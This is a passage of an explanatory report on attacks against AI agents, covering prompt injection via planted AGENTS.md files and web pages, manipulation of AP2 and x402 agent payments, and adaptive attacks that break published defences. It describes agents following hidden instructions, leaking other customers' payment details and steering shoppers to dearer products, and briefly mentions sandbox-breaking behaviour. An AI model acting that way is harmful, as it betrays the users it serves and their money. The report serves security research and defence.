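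The other dates also suggest that attention drew the attackers. Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked on 27 January, and Cruz saw the number of installations jump by 177% between that day and the next. On 29 January, Fogel and Cohen (2026) reported in *Caught in the Wild* on a decoy gateway they had put online. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests that fitted OpenClaw's own protocol. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but Cruz quotes the researchers as saying that the more sophisticated ones skipped the model and attacked the gateway directly. In the earlier condition, V (the value of a successful attack) had risen sharply because so many people had installed the program, while the cost of a search had hardly changed.

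Li and colleagues date the skill marketplace and support for several chat services to the same relaunch on 29 January, so a lot of new code arrived along with the attention, and some of the 470 flaws can't have existed in December. The project also had no mature process for reporting flaws at first, so people may have noticed earlier ones without filing an advisory. But the hundreds of open panels on 25 January and the attacks on the decoy came before the relaunch or on the same day, which suggests that the new code didn't attract the attackers.

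Clawdbot's two quiet months therefore showed only that few people were interested in it.

DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* reports traffic from OpenClaw installations that mostly copied product listings and prices from websites. A notable share of the traffic consisted of attempts to take over accounts and commit payment fraud. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, believes that attackers had compromised some of these agents, but the traffic could also have come from people who installed OpenClaw themselves to run bots.

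### A file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security described an attack on coding agents that needed only a text file. Developers often leave a file named AGENTS.md in a project folder, containing instructions for coding agents that work there. Forever's software found and blocked one on a customer's computer that was written to make OpenAI's agent, Codex, install a malicious package. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

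A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, and Codex trusts that folder once the user has worked in it. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, though most tests used a harmless program in place of the malware. The researchers then wrote their own file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which was much harder to trick. They had to use a different attack, which sent the agent's traffic through their server and exposed the user's login token. It worked about half the time, so two attempts would give about a 75% chance of success.

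Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer, but Forever showed that it could have come through a website. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, so that route is worth closing even if the file arrived another way.

The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This seems too strong, since a developer could have its agent ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before trusting one that the user didn't write. Either change would block this attack route but leave others open, much as blocking one way to send out stolen data leaves other ways.

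### Planted instructions on the web

Large surveys show how common planted instructions are on ordinary websites. For one published in April 2026, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. A language model then sorted the matches, and people reviewed the results. Many matches were articles about prompt injection.

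Most of the real prompt injections Google found were pranks, requests about how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number aimed to steal data and a few tried to delete the user's files, and Google judged all of these unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could amount to a handful of pages. The web archive it searched also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

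For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to deter or detect AI crawlers. Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Like Google, the researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording.

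They also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing injections from the collection, in 5,200 trials. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main article, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

With these figures, an agent that reads 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection every 124 days. If it complied 1% of the time, it would obey one every 34 years. Random web pages therefore pose little danger to a single agent. But attackers can put injections in pages they know agents will read, such as product listings or problem reports, as the attacker in the Cline case did.

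Some attacks already target particular kinds of AI agent. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling AI reviewers to approve the advert. Unit 42 has no confirmed case of this trick fooling an ad-checking system in actual use.

The security firm Forcepoint found injections that try to get agents to send money. One contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments, and another tried to steer payments to a donation link. A third seemed meant only to find out which AI systems would respond. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that the attackers share tools. The article doesn't mention any agent making a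 payment.

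## How AI agents pay, and how their payments can be misdirected

When a person buys something online, the shop and the bank treat the click on "buy" as proof that the customer agreed. An agent can click "buy" too, so the click is now much weaker evidence of the customer's agreement. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and banks better evidence. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, is now developing AP2 as a standard.

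AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A sample order in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, for one pair of women's size 9 gold trainers at $199, shows what each signature covers.

### Five roles and two mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the trainers, puts the order together and makes the purchase.
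- The **merchant** is the shop that sells them.
- The **credential provider** looks after the shopper's payment methods, as a digital wallet does.
- The **merchant payment processor** collects the money for the shop.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the shopper sees the terms and approves them.

One company may play several of these roles. A language model may handle the communication for any role except the trusted surface, and the designers expect one to run the shopping agent. Ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, must do all mandate checks.

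The designers insist on this because they don't trust the agents. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 is therefore meant to limit what a misled agent can do.

A checkout mandate covers what the shopper is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, none of which needs the details of the items. Either kind can be closed, meaning it authorises one finished order, or open, meaning it sets limits within which the agent may finish an order later. Version 0.1 had an intent mandate for the shopper's goal and a cart mandate for the finished order, and some researchers still use those names.

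### Buying with the shopper present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which for the trainers go roughly like this:

1. The shopper asks for the trainers, and the agent assembles an order at the shop.
2. The shop writes out the order, with the item, the $199 price and the delivery and return terms, and signs it.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the shopper has and picks a card.
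4. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. The trusted surface displays them, the shopper approves with, say, a fingerprint, and the surface signs both.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its own current order and starts the payment.
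7. The processor verifies that the token belongs to this order and takes $199. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the order that the shop signed in step 2. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from text, and any change to the text changes the fingerprint. If someone raised the price to $299 after the shopper approved, the hashes would no longer match and the shop's check in step 6 would fail. For the same reason, a thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it for a different order.

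In step 5, the credential provider can send the payment mandate to the card network and get back a token for this purchase. According to AP2's documentation, networks are expected to issue tokens specifically for agents. The token replaces the card number, so the agent and the shop never need to hold the number. The payment can also include a label showing the shopper's bank that an agent took part. These tokens limit where stolen payment details will work, but they don't affect which trainers the agent picks.

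According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout could often replace this whole procedure, because the shopper approves the finished order herself. AP2 makes more of a difference when she isn't there to approve it.

### Buying while the shopper is away

Suppose the trainers go on sale at noon, when the shopper will be in a meeting, so at 11:30 she tells the agent to buy them. The agent drafts open mandates, the trusted surface shows her the limits, and she approves. In the sample data, the open checkout mandate allows one pair of exactly these trainers, from one named shop, for one hour. An open payment mandate can also limit the amount to a set range and the payees to a list. The designers recommend the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

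The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, which others use to verify its signatures, so no other program can use the mandates. At noon the agent builds the order, the shop signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates with the matching private key. The shop and the credential provider each receive an open mandate along with the closed one and check the order against the limits. One pair at $199 from the named shop passes, while two pairs or a different shop would fail. A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can ask for the shopper to come back and approve it personally.

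An agent could try to use the same open mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids it to present a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2 also requires developers to keep the receipts out of the language model's reach, which helps. Credential providers, networks and processors may also refuse overlapping orders, but the specification doesn't require them to.

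### What the signatures prove

If every party does its checks, the signatures prove that nobody has altered the order since the shop signed it, that the payment belongs to that order, and that the shopper approved either the order itself or the limits it falls within. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw.

The signatures don't prove that the shopper made the choice herself. The agent read the listings, compared the trainers and chose a pair before anyone signed anything. Suppose the shop also sells a more expensive pair, at $260, and gets the agent to prefer it. If the shopper is present, she sees its true price and any reason the agent gives for recommending it. She may well approve, and both her signature and the shop's would be genuine. If she is away, the outcome depends on the limits, and "gold trainers under $300" would allow the $260 pair.

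Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) make this their central criticism of AP2 in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They describe Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related standard, as a record for settling disputes afterwards, which doesn't prevent a bad purchase either.

The designers call this problem manipulated discovery and say the limits keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded". Whether the limits do that depends on who sets them and how tight they are.

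### Tests that changed only the text

The first attacks on AP2 purchases appeared in January 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In one attack, a dishonest shop hid an instruction in its product descriptions telling the agent to rank the shop's product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request. In ten trials without the instruction, the agent ranked the products sensibly. In the other attack, a dishonest user asked the agent for another customer's data, and the agent revealed it in two of ten trials.

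Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. A changed ranking may also not lead to a changed purchase, because the shopper still has to approve the order.

Louck and colleagues traced the attacks through to the signed order. They ran Google's sample code for version 0.2, unmodified and with no added defence against prompt injection, and gave it a wallet with 51 fictional customers. In their set-up, the shopper is honest and the attacker is a shop that can write anything in its listings.

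| What the shop's text made the agent do | Gemini model | Test cases | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch another customer's payment details | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Produce an altered order, with valid signatures | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Choose a dearer product | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63% to 81% |

The first model was the default in the sample agents, and the second is its replacement. The rates aren't a ranking of the attacks, because the third row is for a different model. On the older model, the third attack worked only 23.3% of the time, so the replacement was much easier to steer with that attack.

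The first two rates are also the result of practice. Louck and colleagues wrote the first attack in three rounds, and its success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. The second attack's rate rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. Only the wording changed between rounds, not the model. A real attacker can download the sample code and rehearse the same way, so the final rates are a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker could do to an undefended agent, though a careless one would succeed less often.

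The first attack happens early in the purchase, when the agent asks the wallet which cards the shopper has. The agent identifies the customer by email address, and the wallet answers for any address it receives. The shop's text gave the agent a made-up reason, such as a compliance rule, to look up a second customer as well. The agent then received a label for that customer's card, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which is private information but not a usable card number. A mandate could not have prevented the leak because there was no order yet for it to cover.

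The trick worked on a language model, but the underlying flaw is an old one. A server shouldn't trust a caller to say whose account to open, and Louck and colleagues agree that a correct check on the server would stop the leak. Google accepted their report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it, but the sample code still had the flaw when they wrote their paper.

In the second attack, the order contained something the shop had never displayed, a changed price, or a total that didn't match its items. In real use, the altered order would appear on the trusted surface, where the shopper might notice. No people took part in these tests, so the 56% is the share of cases in which the agent produced a wrong order, and the share of shoppers who would approve one is unknown.

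### A false fact works without an instruction

In the third attack, the shop gives the agent false information rather than instructions. For example, its page might say that the maker has discontinued the $199 trainers and replaced them with the $260 pair. An agent that accepts this claim will recommend the $260 pair, as a helpful shop assistant would.

Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages and listings, but this attack does not use a command. A filter cannot simply remove statements about stock, because many of them are true and the shopper wants the agent to consider them. The finished order also looks normal, because the shop did display that product at that price. Louck and colleagues ran automatic checks for mismatches between listing and order on 68 orders that this attack had corrupted, and the checks rejected none.

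The same attack succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models. Paying for a better model didn't help much, since the attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9% of the time and on Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1% of the time. An early run had put Gemini 2.5 Pro at zero, but only because the test cut off its replies before they named a product and then counted them as refusals. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 41.1% of the time.

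Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave in only 1.2% of the time. Otherwise it declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, offered a third option, or checked availability with the shop. This is good evidence that training can produce a model that verifies such claims. But checking with the shop is the weakest of the three responses, because a shop that lied in its listing could also lie when asked.

Separate tests measured how often AI models follow instructions and how often they act on false facts. Recent Claude Opus models followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in about 4% of 90 cases, while xAI's Grok models did so in more than half. When the shop's text stated a false fact instead, 27 models from six organisations acted on it in 71.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 cases and acted on the false fact in 9 of 32. The two tests used different cases,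 so the results suggest that false facts mislead models more often than instructions do, but don't show by how much.

The attack is also very cheap, because searching for effective wording costs little compared with the extra revenue it could bring. Running the 1,440 main test cases on eight models cost $7.35 in fees, and a shop that moved one shopper from the $199 trainers to the $260 pair would take in an extra $61.

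### Why one sample agent had no limits

AP2's limits should cap this kind of loss, but the agent that Louck and colleagues tested had none. Google's sample code includes two shopping agents. The agent for purchases made while the shopper is absent fills in a list of allowed payees and a range for the amount. The agent for purchases made while the shopper is present leaves the constraints empty, and the accompanying code treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied.

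The reason is probably the protocol's design. AP2 puts its limits in open mandates, but a shopper who is present signs closed ones. The developers probably saw no need for limits when she can review the final order and refuse it. That makes her the only check on the agent's choice, and the agent has selected and explained the order she reviews. If the agent tells her that the $199 trainers are no longer available, nothing on the trusted surface contradicts it.

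Developers tend to start from sample code, so some real shopping agents may have the same gap. Louck and colleagues haven't yet run the other sample agent against the third attack from start to finish, so the 73.3% is weak evidence about purchases made while the shopper is away.

### Forty-eight threats

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined everything around the mandates as well as the shop's text. They considered who might attack, what an attacker could reach and how developers might connect the parts, and identified 48 threats. Eight were high-risk in at least one arrangement of the parts.

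| What the attacker corrupts | Threats | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The information from which an agent draws up a mandate | 10 | 2 |
| The evidence of who signed or requested something | 9 | 1 |
| The software, tools and contacts that the system trusts | 13 | 3 |
| The link between a mandate and the current state of the order | 9 | 1 |
| The records that show who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

The count of eight depends heavily on the scoring method. Each threat gets two scores out of ten, one for ordinary technical severity and one for how much the agent's behaviour adds to the danger. The final score is the average of the two, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but not seen in use. A score of 7.0 or more is rated high.

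Poisoning the information behind a mandate has scores of 8.3 and 6.5, so its overall score is (8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2, and it only just qualifies. A flaw with the maximum technical severity that did not depend on the agent's behaviour would score (10 + 0)/2 × 0.97 = 4.85, which is medium. The eight qualifying threats are therefore those that are both serious and specific to agents, and a developer who fixed only those could leave very damaging ordinary flaws in place.

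Eight outside raters scored 25 of the threats with the same method, and 111 of their 120 ratings put the threat in the same band as Aviv and colleagues had. This shows that the scoring is consistent, but not that it measures the right thing.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-risk threats. They had to build their own testbed, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. Their attacks show what happens to a system that has a given weakness, but not how many real systems will have it.

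One demonstration attacks the limits themselves. In it, a shopper asks an agent for a camera costing at most $50, and a second model compares the proposed limits with her request and raises a warning if they differ.

1. The developers change the second model's instructions, so that it now accepts differences that seem justified.
2. A dishonest shop states in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
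3. The shop's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies both into the open mandates, and the second model lets them pass.
4. The shopper sees the $80 described as headroom, gets no warning and approves.
5. The shop charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature is valid, and the payment is within the limit she approved. The limit failed because the agent drafted it from information the attacker supplied. This attack is much harder to carry out than putting a false sentence in a listing, since it needs a mistake by the developers and a shopper who doesn't question the extra room in the limit. But it shows that a spending limit protects the shopper only if its value comes from her.

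The other demonstrations rely less on persuading a model. In one, a payments platform stores all its shops' tokens together without recording which shop each belongs to, so a small shop can retrieve a token belonging to a rival's customer. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs his own shopping agent, which falsely reports that the extra identity check has taken place. A third uses a web address that differs from the real one by one character to move the purchase back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against reusing a mandate. These are mistakes in access control and input checking, like most of the 470 advisories for OpenClaw.

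### x402 and payments between programs

AP2 is designed around shoppers buying from shops. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402 for much smaller payments between programs, and AP2's sample code includes an agent that pays through x402. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code long reserved for future use.

Suppose an agent needs a forecast from a weather service. The service's server replies with a price, such as one cent in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request with the payment attached. The server asks a third party, called the facilitator, to verify the payment and submit it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Then the server sends the forecast. The exchange takes seconds, and nobody opens an account or approves anything.

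A web request succeeds or fails almost at once, but a blockchain payment becomes final gradually and can disappear before then. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found that several attacks exploit this difference in timing. They sent more than 25,000 payment requests through test systems and tried some of the attacks on four live services.

| Attack | What happens | Who loses | Result |
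|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | The server delivers before the payment is final, and the payment then fails | Seller | Up to 5.18% of the time with an honest facilitator, 100% with a dishonest one |
| Settling first | Someone who sees the signed payment submits it before the facilitator can, so the server refuses the request | Buyer | Worked on a public test network |
| Replay | The buyer sends the same payment again and again | Seller | 248 deliveries for one payment on a live service |
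| Stored copies | A server between buyer and seller keeps a copy of the paid content and gives it to others | Seller | 100% in a test with nginx, a common web server; also seen on a live service |
| Steered choice | The attacker writes an appealing description, or lists one service under several names | Buyer | Agents chose the attacker 71.8% of the time with one crafted listing, 60.2% with five names |

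Replay attacks exploit the same bug the voucher shop had. The x402 server checks that a payment is valid without first recording it as used. The blockchain will accept the payment only once, but by then the server may have delivered 248 times. As with the vouchers, the fix is to mark the payment as used before delivering anything.

Preventing early delivery slows down purchases. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three new blocks on the ledger when the purchase is under $1 and at least 12 when it is over $10. On Base, the network in their example, a block takes about two seconds, so the minimum waits are about 6 and 24 seconds. A seller of one-cent forecasts might reasonably accept a few unpaid deliveries in exchange for speed.

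An attacker who steers an agent's choice of seller succeeds before the payment begins, as with the false fact about the trainers, and every later step works correctly. Agents can find sellers through Bazaar, a catalogue of more than 13,000 services. An agent that chooses from it by name and description is relying on text that the sellers wrote.

### From test results to losses

None of the four studies was designed to measure how much money real customers have lost. Most of the tests used invented shoppers and data. Researchers also tested live x402 services, but they did so to find flaws, and they reported their findings to Coinbase.

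Louck and colleagues ran the test closest to everyday use, on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted a false claim about a product into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the same claim was on a web page that the assistant fetched, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the claim was removed from the page. The assistant's protection evidently covered text that users typed but not pages it fetched. A premium version recommended the more expensive product in 11 of 13 trials when the claim was on the page. The assistant only made recommendations and didn't buy anything.

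For a shopper to lose money, her agent has to read the planted text, the text has to mislead the agent, she has to approve the order or have loose limits, and the payment has to go through:

P(loss) = P(reads) × P(misled) × P(approved) × P(paid)

The tests measure the second factor. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 involves a shop with a false claim on its page, the claim misleads the agent 73.3% of the time, half of the shoppers approve, and every payment goes through. Then about 37 purchases in 100,000 go wrong. If dishonest shops were ten times as common, the figure would be about 370, and laboratory tests can't show which is closer to the truth. Aviv and colleagues also didn't measure the last factor, which depends on how often a card network or bank would stop a payment that AP2 had let through.

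There is better evidence that people are trying to misdirect payments, such as the PayPal instructions that Forcepoint found. Attacks that steer an agent's choice of product would be the hardest to count. A shopper who pays $260 for trainers that arrive on time and match the order has no obvious reason to complain, so the purchase would never appear in a bank's fraud figures.

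## What can be found and removed before release

Most of OpenClaw's 470 advisories, and several of the ways to misdirect an agent's payment, resulted from ordinary mistakes in access control and input checking. Makers have good methods for removing such mistakes before release, though each method misses some kinds of flaw. They have no way to remove a language model's tendency to follow planted text. They can train the model to resist such text and then measure how often it still follows it, but it is easy to measure this badly.

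### Mistakes in the design

In threat modelling, a maker writes down who might attack a product, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear threat model for AI agents. It treats the user, the model and the program that runs the model's tools as trusted, but not anything a tool returns, because a stranger may have written it. The attacker can put text in at least one place that the agent reads and can keep trying, but sees only whether an attempt worked.

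Suppose the voucher shop's developers apply this to a shopping agent. They can trust the shopper's request but not product pages, reviews or the courier's messages. They can then see from the design that a delivery address in a product page is a problem, before anyone has written code to accept it.

Threat modelling catches design mistakes, where the code does what its developers intended but is still insecure. OpenClaw's tests confirmed that matching an approved sender by display name worked, but asking who can change a display name would have exposed the flaw. The evidence for the method is mostly cases like this, because nobody builds the same product with and without it to compare. Threat modelling misses coding errors and any attacker the developers didn't think of, such as a dishonest shop when the team assumed every shop was honest.

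### Searching the code

Böhme and Falk's experiments suggest that thorough fuzzing before release removes most of the flaws an attacker with the same fuzzer would find. A fuzzer readily produces messages with false lengths, like the ones that triggered MongoBleed. But the MongoDB server answered those messages without crashing, so the tester would also have needed a tool that monitors the program's memory use to detect the flaw. Fuzzing also tends to miss mistakes in logic, such as a voucher that works twice.

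AI models can find some of these mistakes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of an Anthropic test on 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and missed about 190, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% and missed about 340. These results probably overstate both models' ability, because somebody had already found every flaw in the test and the models may have seen descriptions of some of them in training.

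Mozilla's engineers spent 2026 removing flaws from Firefox with successive Claude models, and each round left fewer and subtler ones. Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 had. A clean scan means only that one model found nothing, so software makers need to scan old code again whenever a better model appears.

### Ruling out a whole class of flaw

Programmers who use C or C++ manage memory by hand, and their mistakes cause many of the most serious flaws. The language Rust checks memory use automatically, except in sections marked as unsafe. Google has been writing more and more of Android in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's yearly count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. According to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the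 first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but luck can't explain the gap. Even if the expected number were 4.7, or about 0.95 per million lines, Google would have found one or none 5% of the time. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if we use the 0.95 figure and assume that people have found only a tenth of the flaws, Rust's rate is still about a hundred times lower.

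Using Rust seems to have sped up Google's developers, although security measures usually slow developers down. They rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and reviewing Rust took 25% less time.

Rust does not prevent logic errors or protect older code that nobody has rewritten. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a critical flaw that let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything. Phones also contain other companies' code. According to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*, attackers exploited a memory flaw that affected more than 200 Qualcomm chipsets.

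A formal proof goes further than Rust's checks, because it shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, whose developers completed a proof in 2009 after years of work. Formal proofs are becoming much less laborious. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

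In a payment agent, the ordinary code that compares an order with the shopper's limits is the obvious candidate for a proof. But a proof only shows that code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Google's sample code treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. If the specification had the same rule, the proof would succeed and the agent could still spend any amount. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "a dishonest listing never misleads the model", so a proof can cover the code around the model but not the model's judgement.

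### Default settings and paid outsiders

A secure default protects users who never change their settings, and it can make a flaw harmless before anyone knows about it. Google's one Rust flaw would have let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Vander Stoep reports that Android's default memory manager, Scudo, made the flaw impossible to exploit by placing guard areas around large blocks of memory. Scudo also made the program crash where the error would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which helped the developers find it. Some manufacturers don't use Scudo, so their phones would have lacked this protection. Users can also undo a secure default, as many OpenClaw owners did when they opened their control panels to the internet.

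In a private bug bounty, a maker invites selected outsiders to attack a product before release and pays them for each flaw they report. Outsiders bring different ideas, so their rate of discovery falls much more slowly than a fuzzer's. The main weakness is that someone who could sell a flaw to criminals or a spyware firm for far more than the reward has a reason not to report it.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

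Developers often test an agent against a standard list of planted texts and report the share that worked. The list stays the same, but real attackers revise their wording. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack to get past it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences by writing attacks, scoring them and revising the promising ones. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from talking a model into breaking its rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers ran automated attacks on every defence, and more than 500 people also attacked some of them. Against most of the 12, the success rate rose above 90%.

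| Defence | What it does | Success rate, fixed attacks | Success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attackers presented the harmful step as something the task required. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, MELON flags them as caused by planted text. Attackers who knew this wrote text that had no harmful effect when the agent was summarising, and 95% of those attacks succeeded.

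On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, between them, succeeded in all.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence score. Their results show that these defences can be broken, but give little indication of how often an ordinary criminal would break them. Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who had few attempts and saw only which ones succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on one model, let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, compared with 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and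 41.8% for adaptive ones.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action open, as in "deal with whatever this email asks", than when the user spelled it out. Test cases with complete instructions will therefore make an agent look safer than it is with real customers.

Fixed lists of test attacks are still useful because they take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and they quickly show whether a new version has become worse. Most text planted on the web to manipulate agents is crude, so a list may give a fair picture of the attacks an agent meets today. But it can't be used to predict what happens once somebody has a reason to study that particular agent.

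### Paying people to attack agents

Red-teaming means trying to break a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models, some not yet released, in 44 invented workplaces with simulated tools. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts heard appeals.

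The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. Attacks delivered through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, so the contest was a cheap way to collect working attacks on models before their release.

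The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a successor with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

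About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but this doesn't show that agents had failed to improve, because the later contest had different models and a harder goal. It also gave attackers more than they would usually have, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for.

By the autumn of 2026, attacks saved from Gray Swan's contests had almost stopped working on the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They had 16 AI agents, in eight teams, search for wording that would make a model call an unrelated tool, sharing notes and their best attempts. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attackers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When Argon ran the attackers, it resisted them in 87 scenarios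 after 150 attempts and in 66 after up to 320.

These tests ran without the separate defences that Google puts around its models. The unwanted tool calls were mostly harmless, and a model might be less likely to make harmful ones. Even so, a model that looked perfect against one attacker failed in a third of the scenarios against a stronger and more persistent one.

A fixed list of attacks can even rank models in the wrong order. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. On a fixed set from Gray Swan's contests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario broke Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 coding scenarios and Opus 5 in 27. With Anthropic's detectors for planted text switched on, those numbers fell to 18 for Fable 5.1 and 11 for Opus 5.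 The two tests used different scenarios, which may explain part of the reversal, but a customer who relied only on the fixed list could easily have picked the model more vulnerable to attack in coding.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a maker runs 1,000 independent tests of its shopping agent and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

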